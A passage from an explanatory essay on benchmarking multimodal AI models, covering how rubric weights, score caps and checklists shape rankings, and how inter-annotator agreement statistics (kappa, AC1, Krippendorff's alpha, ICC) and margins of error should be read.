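| Creativity | 2.75–3.75 | 1.00 | 3.69–4.06 | 0.37 |

On video, the gap between the models' ratings is ten times as large for comprehensiveness as for fluency. On images, the gap for fluency is larger than the gap for comprehensiveness and about as large as the gap for correctness. A high average rating can therefore suggest a ceiling effect but does not prove one, because a few badly written responses can still create a gap between models.

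Other parts of image understanding have also become easy for newer models. 蒋, 鲁 and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models for *多模态大模型图像理解能力年度报告*, an annual report on image understanding led from the University of Hong Kong, and found that basic visual abilities were mature overall. Reasoning and aesthetic judgement now separate the strong models from the weak ones. These are abilities rather than qualities of a response, but the effect on a benchmark is similar because easy items produce high scores whatever the rubric.

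Oi and colleagues kept fluency in MMHE, even though many of its ratings were fives, because without it a correct but badly written text could score well. Fluency ratings still catch failures such as one of their examples, a caption that repeats itself and runs into stray computer code halfway through. Fluency might work better as a minimum requirement than as a fifth of the average, where it mostly adds nearly the same amount to every model's total.

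### How weights decide a ranking

Ant Group's overall score is the average of five equally weighted dimensions. Ming-Lite-Omni leads Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 0.171 on relevance, 0.142 on fluency, 0.115 on correctness and 0.013 on format, but trails by 0.330 on richness. These differences add up to a net lead of 0.111, or 0.022 when averaged over the five dimensions.

Now suppose that richness has weight w and each of the other dimensions has weight 1. Qwen moves ahead when

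0.330 × w > 0.441,

which means when w is greater than about 1.34. Richness would then make up just over 25% of the total instead of 20%. Someone who uses a chatbot mainly for detailed explanations could easily want it to count for that much. On the other hand, doubling the weight of correctness and leaving the rest alone would increase Ming-Lite-Omni's lead to 0.038.

Removing a dimension also changes the result. Without fluency, Qwen would lead by 0.008 on average, so Ming-Lite-Omni's first place depends on a dimension where both models score close to the top of the scale. Qwen would also lead without relevance or without correctness, though by only 0.001 without correctness. These calculations treat the published averages as exact, but rating errors could easily be larger than such small differences, which is another reason not to read much into the order.

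Kuaishou varies the weights with the task, in the following order of importance:

| Type of task | Most to least important |
|---|---|
| Answering questions | Correctness, relevance, comprehensiveness, fluency |
| Describing | Correctness, comprehensiveness, relevance, fluency |
| Creative writing | Relevance and creativity, then correctness and comprehensiveness, then fluency |

This is sensible because a user who asks when the last bus leaves needs the right time above all, while a user who asks for a poem about a bus probably doesn't mind an invented route. Oi and colleagues also expected different dimensions to matter for different tasks, such as correctness and conciseness for answering questions, and completeness for picking out an object.

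The Keye Team ranks the dimensions by importance but doesn't publish their weights, so outsiders can't recalculate its overall scores. Suppose the weights for question answering and for describing are 4, 3, 2 and 1, in each task's order of importance. We can apply them to Ant Group's scores by using richness in place of comprehensiveness and leaving out format. Ming-Lite-Omni then leads Qwen by 4.08 to 4.03 with the question-answering weights, but Qwen leads by 3.983 to 3.978 with the describing weights. Swapping the importance of two dimensions changes the winner, so a benchmark's mix of tasks can matter as much as its rubric.

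### What Kuaishou's cap does

Kuaishou adds a rule that if a response scores below 3 on any dimension, its overall score can't be higher than 3. The Keye Team says this stops high totals from "masking critical deficiencies". In an ordinary weighted average, good grammar and plenty of detail can partly make up for a false answer, but the cap limits this effect.

The two invented responses below show how the cap can pull an overall score below every dimension average, as with Keye-VL on video. They use the question-answering weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, with creativity excluded:

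| | Correctness | Relevance | Comprehensiveness | Fluency | Weighted total | After the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Response 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Average | 3.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

Each response has one serious weakness, but on a different dimension. Averaging each dimension across responses dilutes these weaknesses, whereas the team applies the cap to each response before averaging the totals. The overall average is therefore 3.0, even though every dimension averages at least 3.5.

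The cap seems to have lowered overall scores throughout Kuaishou's evaluation. Seven of the eight overall scores (four models, each on images and video) are lower than all five corresponding dimension averages. The exception is Keye-VL's score on images. With the illustrative weights, Keye-VL's video averages would give a total of about 4.1 rather than 3.33, so the cap probably affected a large share of responses. *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* does not report how many.

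The cap works less well for the two answers about the snake plant, where the terse Answer A scored 2 for richness and the mistaken Answer B scored 1 for correctness. The illustrative weights give A 4.3 and B 3.4, but the cap lowers both to 3 because it applies equally to a lack of detail and a false identification. Capping only for low correctness would leave A at 4.3 and B at 3.

A cap also makes small disagreements have a larger effect on the total. A response with fives on everything except correctness gets a total of 4.2 if the annotators settle on a 3 for correctness, and a total of 3 if they settle on a 2. Because that one-point difference changes the total by 1.2, annotators need an especially clear description of the difference between a 2 and a 3.

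### Weights from a formula

Instead of choosing weights by hand, Oi and colleagues let a model's confidence determine them. Their method, HarmonicEval, is for AI judges. It asks a model to score a text from 1 to 5 on one dimension at a time and records the probability that the model assigns to each possible score. From these probabilities it calculates an average score and a standard deviation, σ, which is small when the model is confident and large when it hesitates between several scores. The weight of each dimension is then

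weight = σ^(−2(1−γ)/γ) / H,

where H makes the weights add up to 1 and γ is a setting that controls how much confidence matters. When γ is 1, all dimensions have equal weight. When γ is 0.5, the weights are proportional to 1/σ², a standard way to combine measurements of unequal precision. As γ approaches 0, only the most confident score counts. Oi and colleagues use 0.75.

Suppose the judge gives a text a 90% chance of scoring 5 for fluency and a 10% chance of scoring 4. The average is 4.9 and the standard deviation (σ) is 0.3. For correctness, it gives scores of 2, 3 and 4 equal chances, so the average is 3 and σ is about 0.82. If these were the only two dimensions, fluency would get nearly twice the weight of correctness, and the total would be 4.26 instead of the 3.95 that equal weights give.

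This example also shows that a method that rewards confidence may favor less important qualities. It is often easy to see that a text is fluent but hard to tell whether it is true, even though truth matters more.

In practice, the formula's elaborate weights did little better than equal ones. Oi and colleagues found that its totals matched the annotators' choices of the best of three responses 73.4% of the time, against 72.6% for a simple average. With only 100 inputs per task, that difference is a handful of judgements. Asking the model directly for one overall score, with all five dimensions in the instructions, gave 72.0%. Relying almost entirely on the most confident dimension gave only 57.7%, so combining the dimensions clearly helped.

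### One total or several scores

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to weigh its strengths against its weaknesses, and a total score makes that weighting explicit. If the developer fixes the weights before seeing any results, a total also makes it harder to pick whichever score looks best. With only the separate scores in Kuaishou's image results, all four developers could advertise a first place, because each model has or shares the highest score on at least one dimension: Keye-VL on correctness, MiMo-VL on comprehensiveness, InternVL3 on relevance, and Qwen on fluency and creativity.

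Scoring each dimension separately takes more work. Oi and colleagues report that as they added dimensions, even experts found it difficult to stay consistent, and annotation took longer. When they tried crowdsourcing, the scores followed the rubric only after they explained the rating process to annotators directly. There is also evidence that raters let one dimension influence another, which would make the scores partly redundant.

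The main argument against a total score is that it can hide changes users would notice. When Yu and colleagues trained an existing model, SenseNova-U1, on their own data, its text richness score rose from 21.83 to 28.17, while its score for producing images that fit the preceding text fell from 87.29 to 83.02. The average of IntReal's seven scores rose only from 71.88 to 72.31.

Even when dimensions are weighted equally, one on which models differ greatly affects the ranking more than one on which they all score about the same. In IntReal, Google's NanoBanana2 averages 84.84, 11.03 points ahead of the best openly available model. Text richness contributes 9.00 of those points, because NanoBanana2 scores 90.80 on it and the other model 27.83. NanoBanana2 is behind on the variety of its images and on how well they fit the text. Yu and colleagues call their average "a convenient reference for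 coarse-grained comparison" and recommend reading the separate scores.

Annotators can also give an overall verdict directly. Oi and colleagues asked annotators to choose the best of three responses, because they thought the five levels of an overall quality scale would be too difficult to define without introducing bias. A direct choice lets annotators decide what matters for each item, but leaves no record of those decisions. ProBench has the same limitation, because its judge considers correctness, helpfulness, relevance, conciseness and completeness but gives only a single comparison on a five-point scale. A reader who cares mostly about correctness therefore can't recalculate the ranking. Publishing the total, the score for each dimension and the weights would let readers do this.

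### General scales and checklists

The dimensions so far have broad definitions because they apply to many prompts. With a phrase like "all essential aspects", each annotator has to decide what was essential. The alternative is to write criteria for each prompt. For the snake plant, the criteria might be that the response names the plant correctly, recommends bright indirect light, and says to let the soil dry before watering. An annotator can mark each one yes or no, which takes much less judgement.

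Writing good criteria is difficult, though. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had annotators write several criteria for each prompt, and three people then independently judged which of two responses better met each one. Although the annotators were doctoral students in computer science with detailed guidelines, the team discarded 23% of the instances because the criteria were invalid and a further 15% because the annotators' preferences conflicted. The remaining instances were useful because they made the basis of each preference explicit. One response can win on brevity and the other on detail, which a general preference score would record as disagreement.

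Yu and colleagues had an AI model write checklists for the images in IntReal. The model used the text and pictures that came before an image to list what the image should show, without seeing the image itself. Each item had to describe a single visible property and make sense on its own. The model then tested the real images against its lists. The team kept a sample if every real image passed at least one item and the images passed at least half of the items overall. A recipe photo from a real website could therefore fail several of the requirements used to judge generated photos, which suggests that some of the requirements were guesses.

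Scoring a checklist raises the problem of weights again. In IntReal, an image that passes none of its items gets 0, and an image that passes one gets half the points. With five items, passing three gives 75% and passing all five gives 100%. This rewards an image for having some connection to the text, whichever item it passes. If the plant checklist worked the same way, Answer B could get at least half marks for its watering advice despite naming the wrong plant. An author can give the plant's name more weight or make it compulsory, but has to make such decisions for every prompt.

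Checklists also miss whatever their writers didn't anticipate. Answer B said that the gel in the plant's leaves soothes burns, which is potentially harmful advice for someone who owns a snake plant. Someone writing criteria from the photo and the question probably wouldn't have included an item about burns. An annotator using a general correctness scale could still mark the claim down if they checked it.

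## What agreement statistics and sample sizes can show

A benchmark's published score contains error from its annotators, who can follow the same rubric and still score an answer differently, and from its questions, which are only a sample of what users might ask. Agreement statistics help estimate the error from annotators. Margins of error describe how much a result might change with different questions, and they shrink as the number of questions grows.

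### Agreement and chance

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of items that two annotators label the same way. With three or more annotators, it is usually the share of pairs that agree, so a two-to-one split counts as one agreeing pair out of three. Percent agreement does not correct for guessing, so two annotators who chose between two labels by tossing coins would still agree on about half the items.

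Chance-corrected coefficients subtract the agreement that guessing would produce and rescale the rest:

coefficient = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. The coefficient is 1 if the annotators always agree, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often.

The best-known version is Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960 and compares two annotators. It assumes that each would guess at their own usual rate. If one says yes to a share p of the items and the other to a share q, then

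Pe = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Gwet's AC1, introduced in 2001, has the same overall form but a different Pe. For yes-or-no labels, with m as the average of p and q, it is

Pe = 2m(1 − m).

AC1's chance-agreement term cannot exceed 0.5, whereas kappa's Pe approaches 1 when both annotators say yes to nearly everything. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, note that the two coefficients are equal when half the labels are positive. As the labels become more lopsided, AC1 gets closer to percent agreement.

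### The same 90% agreement in two situations

Suppose two annotators judge 100 responses as fluent or not, and then as correct or not:

| | Fluency | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 90 | 50 |
| Only the first says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Both say no | 0 | 40 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Pe for kappa | 0.905 | 0.505 |
| Kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Pe for AC1 | 0.095 | 0.495 |
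| AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

For fluency, each annotator says yes 95% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. The observed agreement of 0.90 is slightly lower, so kappa is slightly negative. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. It arises easily when ratings show a ceiling effect.

Many researchers respond by switching to AC1. But suppose the annotators had never read the responses, and each had independently rejected 5% of them at random. They would agree about 90.5% of the time. Kappa would be about 0 and AC1 about 0.90, a little higher than for the annotators in the table. A high AC1 therefore doesn't show that annotators can recognize a badly written response.

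A low kappa for fluency doesn't show that the annotators can't spot bad writing. If both annotators had said no to two of the ten disputed responses, kappa for fluency would rise from −0.05 to 0.29. The same change would raise kappa for correctness only from 0.80 to 0.84. With so few rejected responses, a couple of judgements can change kappa for fluency substantially. Finding out whether the annotators can spot bad writing would require giving them more badly written responses to rate.

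Percent agreement and AC1 are reassuring if a developer wants to know whether another annotator would probably have given the same label. Kappa is more useful if the developer wants to use the fluency scores to tell models apart, because the annotators each rejected five responses but never the same one.

### Real cases of the paradox

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 for all such analyses, but its own data are a reason for caution. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials, including by whether each trial had assigned treatments to individuals or to whole communities. On this question, all three evaluators agreed on 84% of the trials. Kappa was 0.04, with a 95% interval from −1 to 1, and AC1 was 0.88. One evaluator labelled four trials as community trials, another six, and the third none. These totals imply that only one trial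 got the label from two evaluators, so the labels could not have provided a reliable list of community trials.

The evaluators also classified the trials' designs, with a kappa of 0.23 and an AC1 of 0.78. Zec and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators lacked the expertise to recognize the less common designs, so the low kappa reflected a real weakness that the AC1 alone would have hidden.

A comparison between AI judges also shows why kappa is worth keeping. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had models label whether medical answers recommended laboratory tests or a specialist. One pair of models agreed on 97.58% of the answers and another on 96.24%, mostly because nearly all their labels were "no". Kappa was 0.000 for the first pair and 0.375 for the second, so only the second pair agreed much on the rare "yes" labels.

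A reported kappa is sometimes a convention rather than a calculated value. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), a review of AI models for satellite and map data, reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, although its raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one and on all 14 for the other. But if all raters give every item the same score, Pe is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero, so kappa is undefined.

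The paradox also matters for chatbot ratings. Hosking and colleagues used AC1 for the ten error types in their study and found a value of 0.94 for whether a response was a refusal. In a related experiment, models without special instructions refused about 3.5% of requests. Annotators who randomly marked 3.5% of responses as refusals would reach an AC1 of about 0.93. The agreement is probably genuine because refusals are easy to spot, but the coefficient alone can't establish this.

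Some recent studies report percent agreement, kappa and AC1 together, including *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) and *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). Publishing the four counts behind these statistics is even better. In the fluency example, when one annotator said yes, the other agreed 95% of the time, but when one said no, the other never agreed. For correctness, the figures are 91% and 89%. These percentages explain the difference between the two dimensions without any correction for chance.

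Verbal labels for the coefficients are less helpful. A common scale by Landis and Koch calls 0.41 to 0.60 moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. By this scale, the annotators who rolled dice would be in almost perfect agreement. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary. Geijer and colleagues warn against applying the scale to AC1 and advise making only broad comparisons of kappa between studies.

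### Ordered scores and missing ratings

Most of the benchmarks with separate dimensions use scores from 1 to 5, where a disagreement between 4 and 5 is less serious than one between 1 and 5. Ordinary kappa treats both disagreements alike. Weighted kappa counts smaller disagreements less, and its quadratic version squares the gap, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 4 and 5. In the geospatial review, raters disagreed most about how easy models were to access and deploy, but always by one level, and the quadratic-weighted kappa was still 0.912. The weighted version of AC1 is called AC2.

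Krippendorff's alpha works with ordered or unordered scores, any number of annotators, and missing ratings. This makes it useful when a company divides a large job among many people. It starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average disagreement between scores for the same response, and De is the average disagreement between any two scores in the data. Suppose three annotators produce the following scores, with two gaps:

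| Response | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | – |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | – | 5 | 5 |

If disagreement is the squared difference between two scores, it averages 0.40 within responses (Do, weighting each response by its number of scores) and 2.87 across the whole table (De), so alpha is 1 − 0.40 / 2.87 = 0.86. If the scores are treated as unordered labels and every mismatch counts as 1, Do is still 0.40, but De falls to 0.78 and alpha to 0.49. Because the same ten scores can produce such different alphas, an alpha is hard to interpret unless the paper reporting it also states how disagreement was measured.

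Alpha is also about −0.05 for the fluency example, so it does not avoid the kappa paradox. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these statistics, equates alpha with Cohen's kappa when there are two annotators and unordered labels. Strictly, alpha is closer to Scott's pi, an older coefficient that assumes both annotators guess each label at the same rate.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, treats scores as ordinary numbers. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. For a single annotator, one common version is

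ICC = Vi / (Vi + Va + Ve),

where Vi is the variance between items, Va is the variance from some annotators being stricter than others, and Ve is the remaining error. If these are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, the ICC is 0.40. Another version measures consistency and leaves out Va, which raises the figure to 0.44. It suits a comparison in which everyone scores every model, because an annotator who is always one point too strict doesn't change the ranking.

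A ceiling effect lowers the ICC too. If nearly all responses are equally fluent, Vi is close to zero, and even small disagreements produce a low coefficient.

The ICC also assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is the same size as the step from 4 to 5, as do the averages in benchmark tables. Geijer and colleagues say that a mean of ordered grades is not meaningful and that researchers should report the median, although they still list the ICC among the suitable methods for such grades. Medians would be of little use for comparing fluency, because every model would probably have a median of 5.

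The choice of coefficient depends mainly on the type of score and the number of annotators:

| Statistic | Suitable scores | Annotators | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Labels | Two, or all pairs | Makes no allowance for guessing |
| Cohen's kappa | Labels, or ordered scores if weighted | Two | Unstable when nearly all items get one label |
| Fleiss' kappa | Labels | Two or more, with the same number for each item | As for Cohen's kappa, and no gaps allowed |
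| Krippendorff's alpha | Labels, ordered scores or numbers | Two or more, gaps allowed | Depends on how it measures disagreement |
| Gwet's AC1 and AC2 | Labels (AC1) or ordered scores (AC2) | Two or more, gaps allowed | Can be high when annotators guess |
| ICC | Numbers, often ordered scores | Two or more, gaps allowed | Has several versions that give different results |

### The reliability of one annotator and of a panel

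Averaging the scores of several annotators cancels out some of their individual errors, so a panel's average is more reliable than one person's score. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates by how much. If r is the reliability of one annotator and k is the number of annotators, the reliability of their average is

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.40 and three annotators, this is 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67. Dividing Va and Ve by three in the ICC formula gives the same answer.

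| Annotators | Reliability of the average if r = 0.40 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.86 |
| 14 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

A panel can therefore have high reliability even when its annotators disagree a lot. If nine annotators have a panel reliability of 0.90, the reliability of a single annotator is only 0.50. The formula can also confirm that agreement was high. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports a panel ICC of 0.996 for nine annotators, whose scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. Putting 0.967 into the formula gives 0.996, so in this unusual case the individual annotators were nearly as consistent as the panel.

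Researchers often label the single-annotator version ICC(2,1) and the panel version ICC(2,k). Geijer and colleagues think readers can't understand an ICC without being told which version it is. They suggest publishing both when the single-annotator figure is low and the panel figure is high. The panel figure is the relevant one for benchmarks that average scores from panels of that size. The single-annotator figure shows how reliable one person's score is and makes it easier to compare studies with different numbers of annotators.

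The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that annotators make independent errors. If all of them mistake a snake plant for an aloe vera, adding more annotators of the same kind will make the average rating more repeatable but no more accurate.

### The margin of error of a win rate

Even perfectly consistent annotators would produce a somewhat different win rate on a new set of questions. The usual 95% margin of error is

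1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the win rate and n is the number of items. If developers repeated a test many times with new questions of the same kind, an interval of this width around each result would contain the true win rate about 95% of the time. For a win rate of 50%, the margins are:

| Items | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 150 | 8.0 percentage points |
| 300 | 5.7 |
| 1,025 | 3.1 |
| 2,401 | 2.0 |

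Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items. With 150 items, a model that wins 55% of its comparisons could easily be no better than its competitor.

Ties reduce the margin of error slightly, because each counts as half a win and so falls between a win and a loss. The earlier example of a 60% win rate in 200 comparisons, 20 of them ties, has a margin of 6.4 points. On the chess-like scale, its lead of about 70 points could be anything from about 25 to 120.

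Extra votes on the same comparisons reduce the margin of error less than votes on new comparisons do, especially when annotators agree closely. Suppose three annotators each judge the same 150 comparisons, and their votes on the same comparison have a correlation of 0.40. Treating the 450 votes as independent would give a margin of error of 4.6 percentage points. But they contain only as much information as 450 / (1 + 2 × 0.40) = 250 independent votes, so the correct margin is 6.2 points.

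### The leads of 0.02 points

Average ratings have margins of error too, but calculating them requires the spread of the scores, which neither Ant Group nor Kuaishou has published. We have to assume a value. When two models answer the same questions, what matters is how much the difference between their scores varies from item to item. Suppose this difference has a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The margin is then 1.96 × 0.7 / √n:

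| Comparison with Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Items | Lead | Assumed margin | Spread at which the lead equals the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ming-Lite-Omni, average | 1,025 | 0.022 | 0.043 | 0.36 |
| Keye-VL, video | 150 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.125 |

Both leads are well within their margins. The last column shows how small the spread would have to be to change this conclusion. For Keye-VL, the gap between the two models' scores would have to be almost the same on every video, which is hard to believe when each model does much better than the other on some types of task. Ming-Lite-Omni's lead would need a spread of less than 0.36. That is less far-fetched, because averaging five dimensions evens out some of the variation, but the models would still have to perform similarly on most questions.

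The separate dimensions are more informative. Even if the differences on a single dimension have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the margin of error with 1,025 items is only 0.09. In *Ming-Omni*'s scores, Ming-Lite-Omni trails by 0.330 in richness and leads by 0.171 in relevance. Both differences are much larger than the margin of error, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain them.

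Annotators can also differ in how much they favor one model over another, and adding questions doesn't reduce the error this causes. Suppose three annotators score every question, and the average lead they give a model varies between annotators with a standard deviation of 0.1. This alone adds a standard error of 0.1 / √3 = 0.058, so the margin of error would stay above about 0.11 even with a million questions. To measure a lead of 0.02 in a wider population of users, a developer would need many more annotators as well as more questions.

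### An 87% win rate and a rise of 0.07 points

Ant Ling reports that Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 won 87.07% of comparisons with its predecessor, although its average score was only 0.069 points higher. Whether these figures are compatible depends on how much the score difference between the two versions varies from item to item.

A simple model assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution, that there are no ties, and that the response with the higher score always wins. If the average difference is d and the standard deviation is s, the expected win rate is

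P = Φ(d / s),

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. A win rate of 87.07% requires d / s to be about 1.13, so s would have to be 0.069 / 1.13, or about 0.06 points. This is implausibly small. If one annotator gives whole-number scores on five dimensions, changing a single score by one point already changes the average by 0.2.

With the more realistic spread of 0.7 points, an average gain of 0.069 would produce a win rate of only 54%. To reach 87%, version 1.5 would have to score 0.79 points above its predecessor's average of 4.296. Its own average would then be 5.09, on a scale that apparently ends at 5.

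Ties could explain part of the discrepancy. Suppose version 1.5 scored 0.2 points higher on 40.5% of the items, 0.2 points lower on 6%, and the same on the rest. Its average would rise by 0.069. It would win 87% of the comparisons if ties were excluded, but 67% if each tie counted as half a win. Ant Ling does not state how it counted ties or how many comparisons it made.

The questions were probably different as well. Ant Ling says that the win rate comes from "internal adversarial evaluation sets" but doesn't define them. Developers usually choose adversarial questions because they are likely to make a model fail. If they chose questions that the original model had answered badly, the upgraded model would tend to win even if its overall quality were the same, because it would probably fail on different questions. The 87% could then be accurate for those questions but a poor guide to what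 an ordinary user would notice.

Win rates and average scores can rank two models differently. A model that loses 60 comparisons by 0.2 points and wins 40 by a full point has a win rate of 40%, but its average score is 0.28 points higher than the other model's. A developer who cares about rare, serious failures should look at the size of the differences, since a win rate counts narrow and overwhelming wins equally.

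### What developers should publish

The most useful thing to publish is the raw ratings, with one row per judgement listing the item, model, annotator, dimension and score. Codes can replace the annotators' names. The file should contain the scores from before any adjudication and the order in which each annotator saw the responses. Other researchers could then calculate whichever coefficient they prefer and check how much the ranking depends on a few items or one unusually strict annotator.

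Developers should also report agreement for each dimension instead of a single figure for the whole evaluation. James recommends confidence intervals for agreement coefficients, and measures of how widely the labels vary, since disagreement may reflect real ambiguity in the task. If two annotators agree on 90 of 100 items, the margin of error for their agreement rate is about 6 percentage points.

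Confidence intervals for scores and win rates should account for ratings that share an item or an annotator. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and recalculates the result, can account for this. Each draw should keep all the responses and ratings for an item together, because one difficult question can affect every model. It should also resample the annotators. With only three annotators, the estimate is very rough, so it is better to spread the work among at least a dozen people, with enough overlap to compare them.

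A company can do all of this without revealing its test questions. Kuaishou could publish every score under an item number, and outsiders could calculate agreement and margins of error without seeing the videos.

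## How far annotators agree with each other and with themselves

Two people choosing between the same two AI outputs agreed 56% of the time in one study and 95% in another. Studies use different tasks, outputs and raters, so agreement in one is a poor guide to agreement in the next. Researchers less often ask one person to judge the same responses twice, but these repeats matter because we should not expect two annotators to agree with each other more often than they agree, on average, with themselves.

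### Agreement on side-by-side choices

Early papers on training chatbots with human preferences reported agreement of roughly 60% to 80%. Ouyang and colleagues found that the annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, while annotators who had produced none of it agreed about 77% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reported about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers.

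*TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement near the top of that range. Three PhD students, all native Chinese speakers, compared 300 pairs of chatbot answers to questions based on university subjects, picking either answer or calling a tie. Any two students gave the same verdict on 77% to 80% of the pairs.

Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026), in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, found much less agreement about persuasiveness. They recruited 288 people online and showed each 10 pairs of arguments for banning single-use plastics, from a pool of 50 pairs. Participants had to choose one argument from each pair and could not call a tie. They agreed 56.0% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.118.

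Three 2026 studies of related judgements provide further examples within the range of agreement: *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* and *ReFigBench*, which tests how well AI models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides.

| Study | Raters and task | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
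| *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* | Participants chose which of two captions fitted its image better | 95% | Kappa 0.85 |
| Jin and colleagues | Three PhD students, 300 pairs of answers | 77–80% | – |
| *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* | 13 listeners, 100 pairs of captions describing how someone speaks | 67.3% | Alpha 0.347 |
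| *ReFigBench* | More than one annotator for each of 154 pairs of rebuilt figures | 59.1% | – |
| Bamberger and colleagues | 288 people, 50 pairs of arguments | 56.0% | Alpha 0.118 |

Agreement of 56% is close to what coin tosses would produce, but it is possible even when a clear majority prefers one option. If two-thirds of people prefer argument A and one-third prefer B, two people picked at random will agree (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 56% of the time. In the persuasiveness study, each pair received about 58 votes. If we treat the alpha of 0.118 as the reliability of a single vote, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.89 for the vote shares. Another 58 people of the same kind would probably produce similar vote shares, although one person's choice is a poor guide to another's. With three annotators per pair, as in many company benchmarks, the reliability would be only 0.29.

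### Why the figures differ

People agree more easily when one response is much better than the other. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* gives this as one reason for its 95% agreement, since many of its comparisons paired a caption rated very low with one rated high. Jin and colleagues gathered answers from 65 models of very different sizes and selected varied answers, so many of their pairs probably had an obvious winner. In the persuasiveness study, by contrast, one model wrote all the arguments, and they all supported the same policy.

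Bamberger and colleagues also checked this explanation by sorting their pairs into three groups by the gap in quality, as scored by an AI model. Agreement was 58.4%, 51.5% and 58.3% in the three groups, so it did not rise with the gap. The model's scores may not have reflected what the participants found persuasive, or the gaps may all have been too small to matter. In *ReFigBench*, by contrast, an AI judge and human annotators chose the same figure about half the time when the judge scored the two figures within two points of each other, and 87% of the time when the gap was more than ten points.

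Without a tie option, annotators who see no difference between two responses have to guess, which lowers agreement. A tie option also changes how often annotators would agree by chance. If the PhD students had chosen at random, any two of them would have agreed about 50% of the time if they never called a tie, and about 33% if they used all three options equally often. Their average agreement of 78% therefore corresponds to a chance-corrected value of about 0.57 if they called no ties and 0.68 if a third of their votes were ties, assuming that first and second answers won equally often.

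Expertise and training probably help too, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the task, because the most consistent raters in these studies often had the easiest comparisons. Clear instructions do not guarantee agreement. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) had four people independently score 168 images on a three-level scale, with a reference explanation for each image. On average, any two raters gave the same score only 57.6% of the time. Some were stricter than others, with average scores ranging from 0.82 to 1.26. The sample was also unusually demanding, because it contained equal numbers of images that an AI judge had scored low, middling and high, rather than mostly easy cases.

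Researchers can also raise agreement by removing difficult items, sending disagreements back to annotators, or removing unreliable raters before they calculate it. Suppose two annotators agree on 70 of 100 items, and a reviewer sends 20 of the other 30 back to them until their answers match. Agreement is now 90%, but a new pair of annotators would still start at about 70%. Removing careless raters is easier to defend if researchers identify them with attention checks or similar tests. If they remove people for disagreeing with the majority, they will get high agreement whatever the quality of the judgements.

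### Agreement on separate dimensions

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *INTERMT*, measured agreement on nine dimensions of conversations that mix text and images. Their 30 full-time annotators scored individual turns and then whole conversations, mostly on a scale from 0 to 3. For three dimensions, the researchers also measured agreement when annotators wrote down the reasons for their scores, criticisms of the response and suggestions for improving it:

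| Dimension | Agreement | With written feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole conversation** | | |
| Awareness of context | 82.1% | – |
| Helpfulness and completeness | 81.4% | – |
| Recognition of crucial steps | 83.7% | 88.3% |
| Consistency of images and text | 80.6% | – |
| Coherence of visual style | 83.2% | – |
| **Single turn** | | |
| Consistency of images and text | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| Visual quality | 84.1% | 85.8% |
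| Coherence with earlier turns | 85.9% | – |
| Text quality | 86.3% | – |

Agreement is slightly higher on scores for single turns than on those for whole conversations, perhaps because annotators have less to remember and weigh. But the highest and lowest dimensions differ by only 5.7 points, and Chen and colleagues give each figure an uncertainty of 2.0 to 3.5 points, so the exact order of the dimensions means little. They say written feedback raised agreement by 5 to 10 points, but their table shows gains of 1.7 to 4.6 points.

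The percentages also include any agreement by chance. Such agreement is especially likely for visual style, because the rubric sets a default score of 3 when only one turn contains an image.

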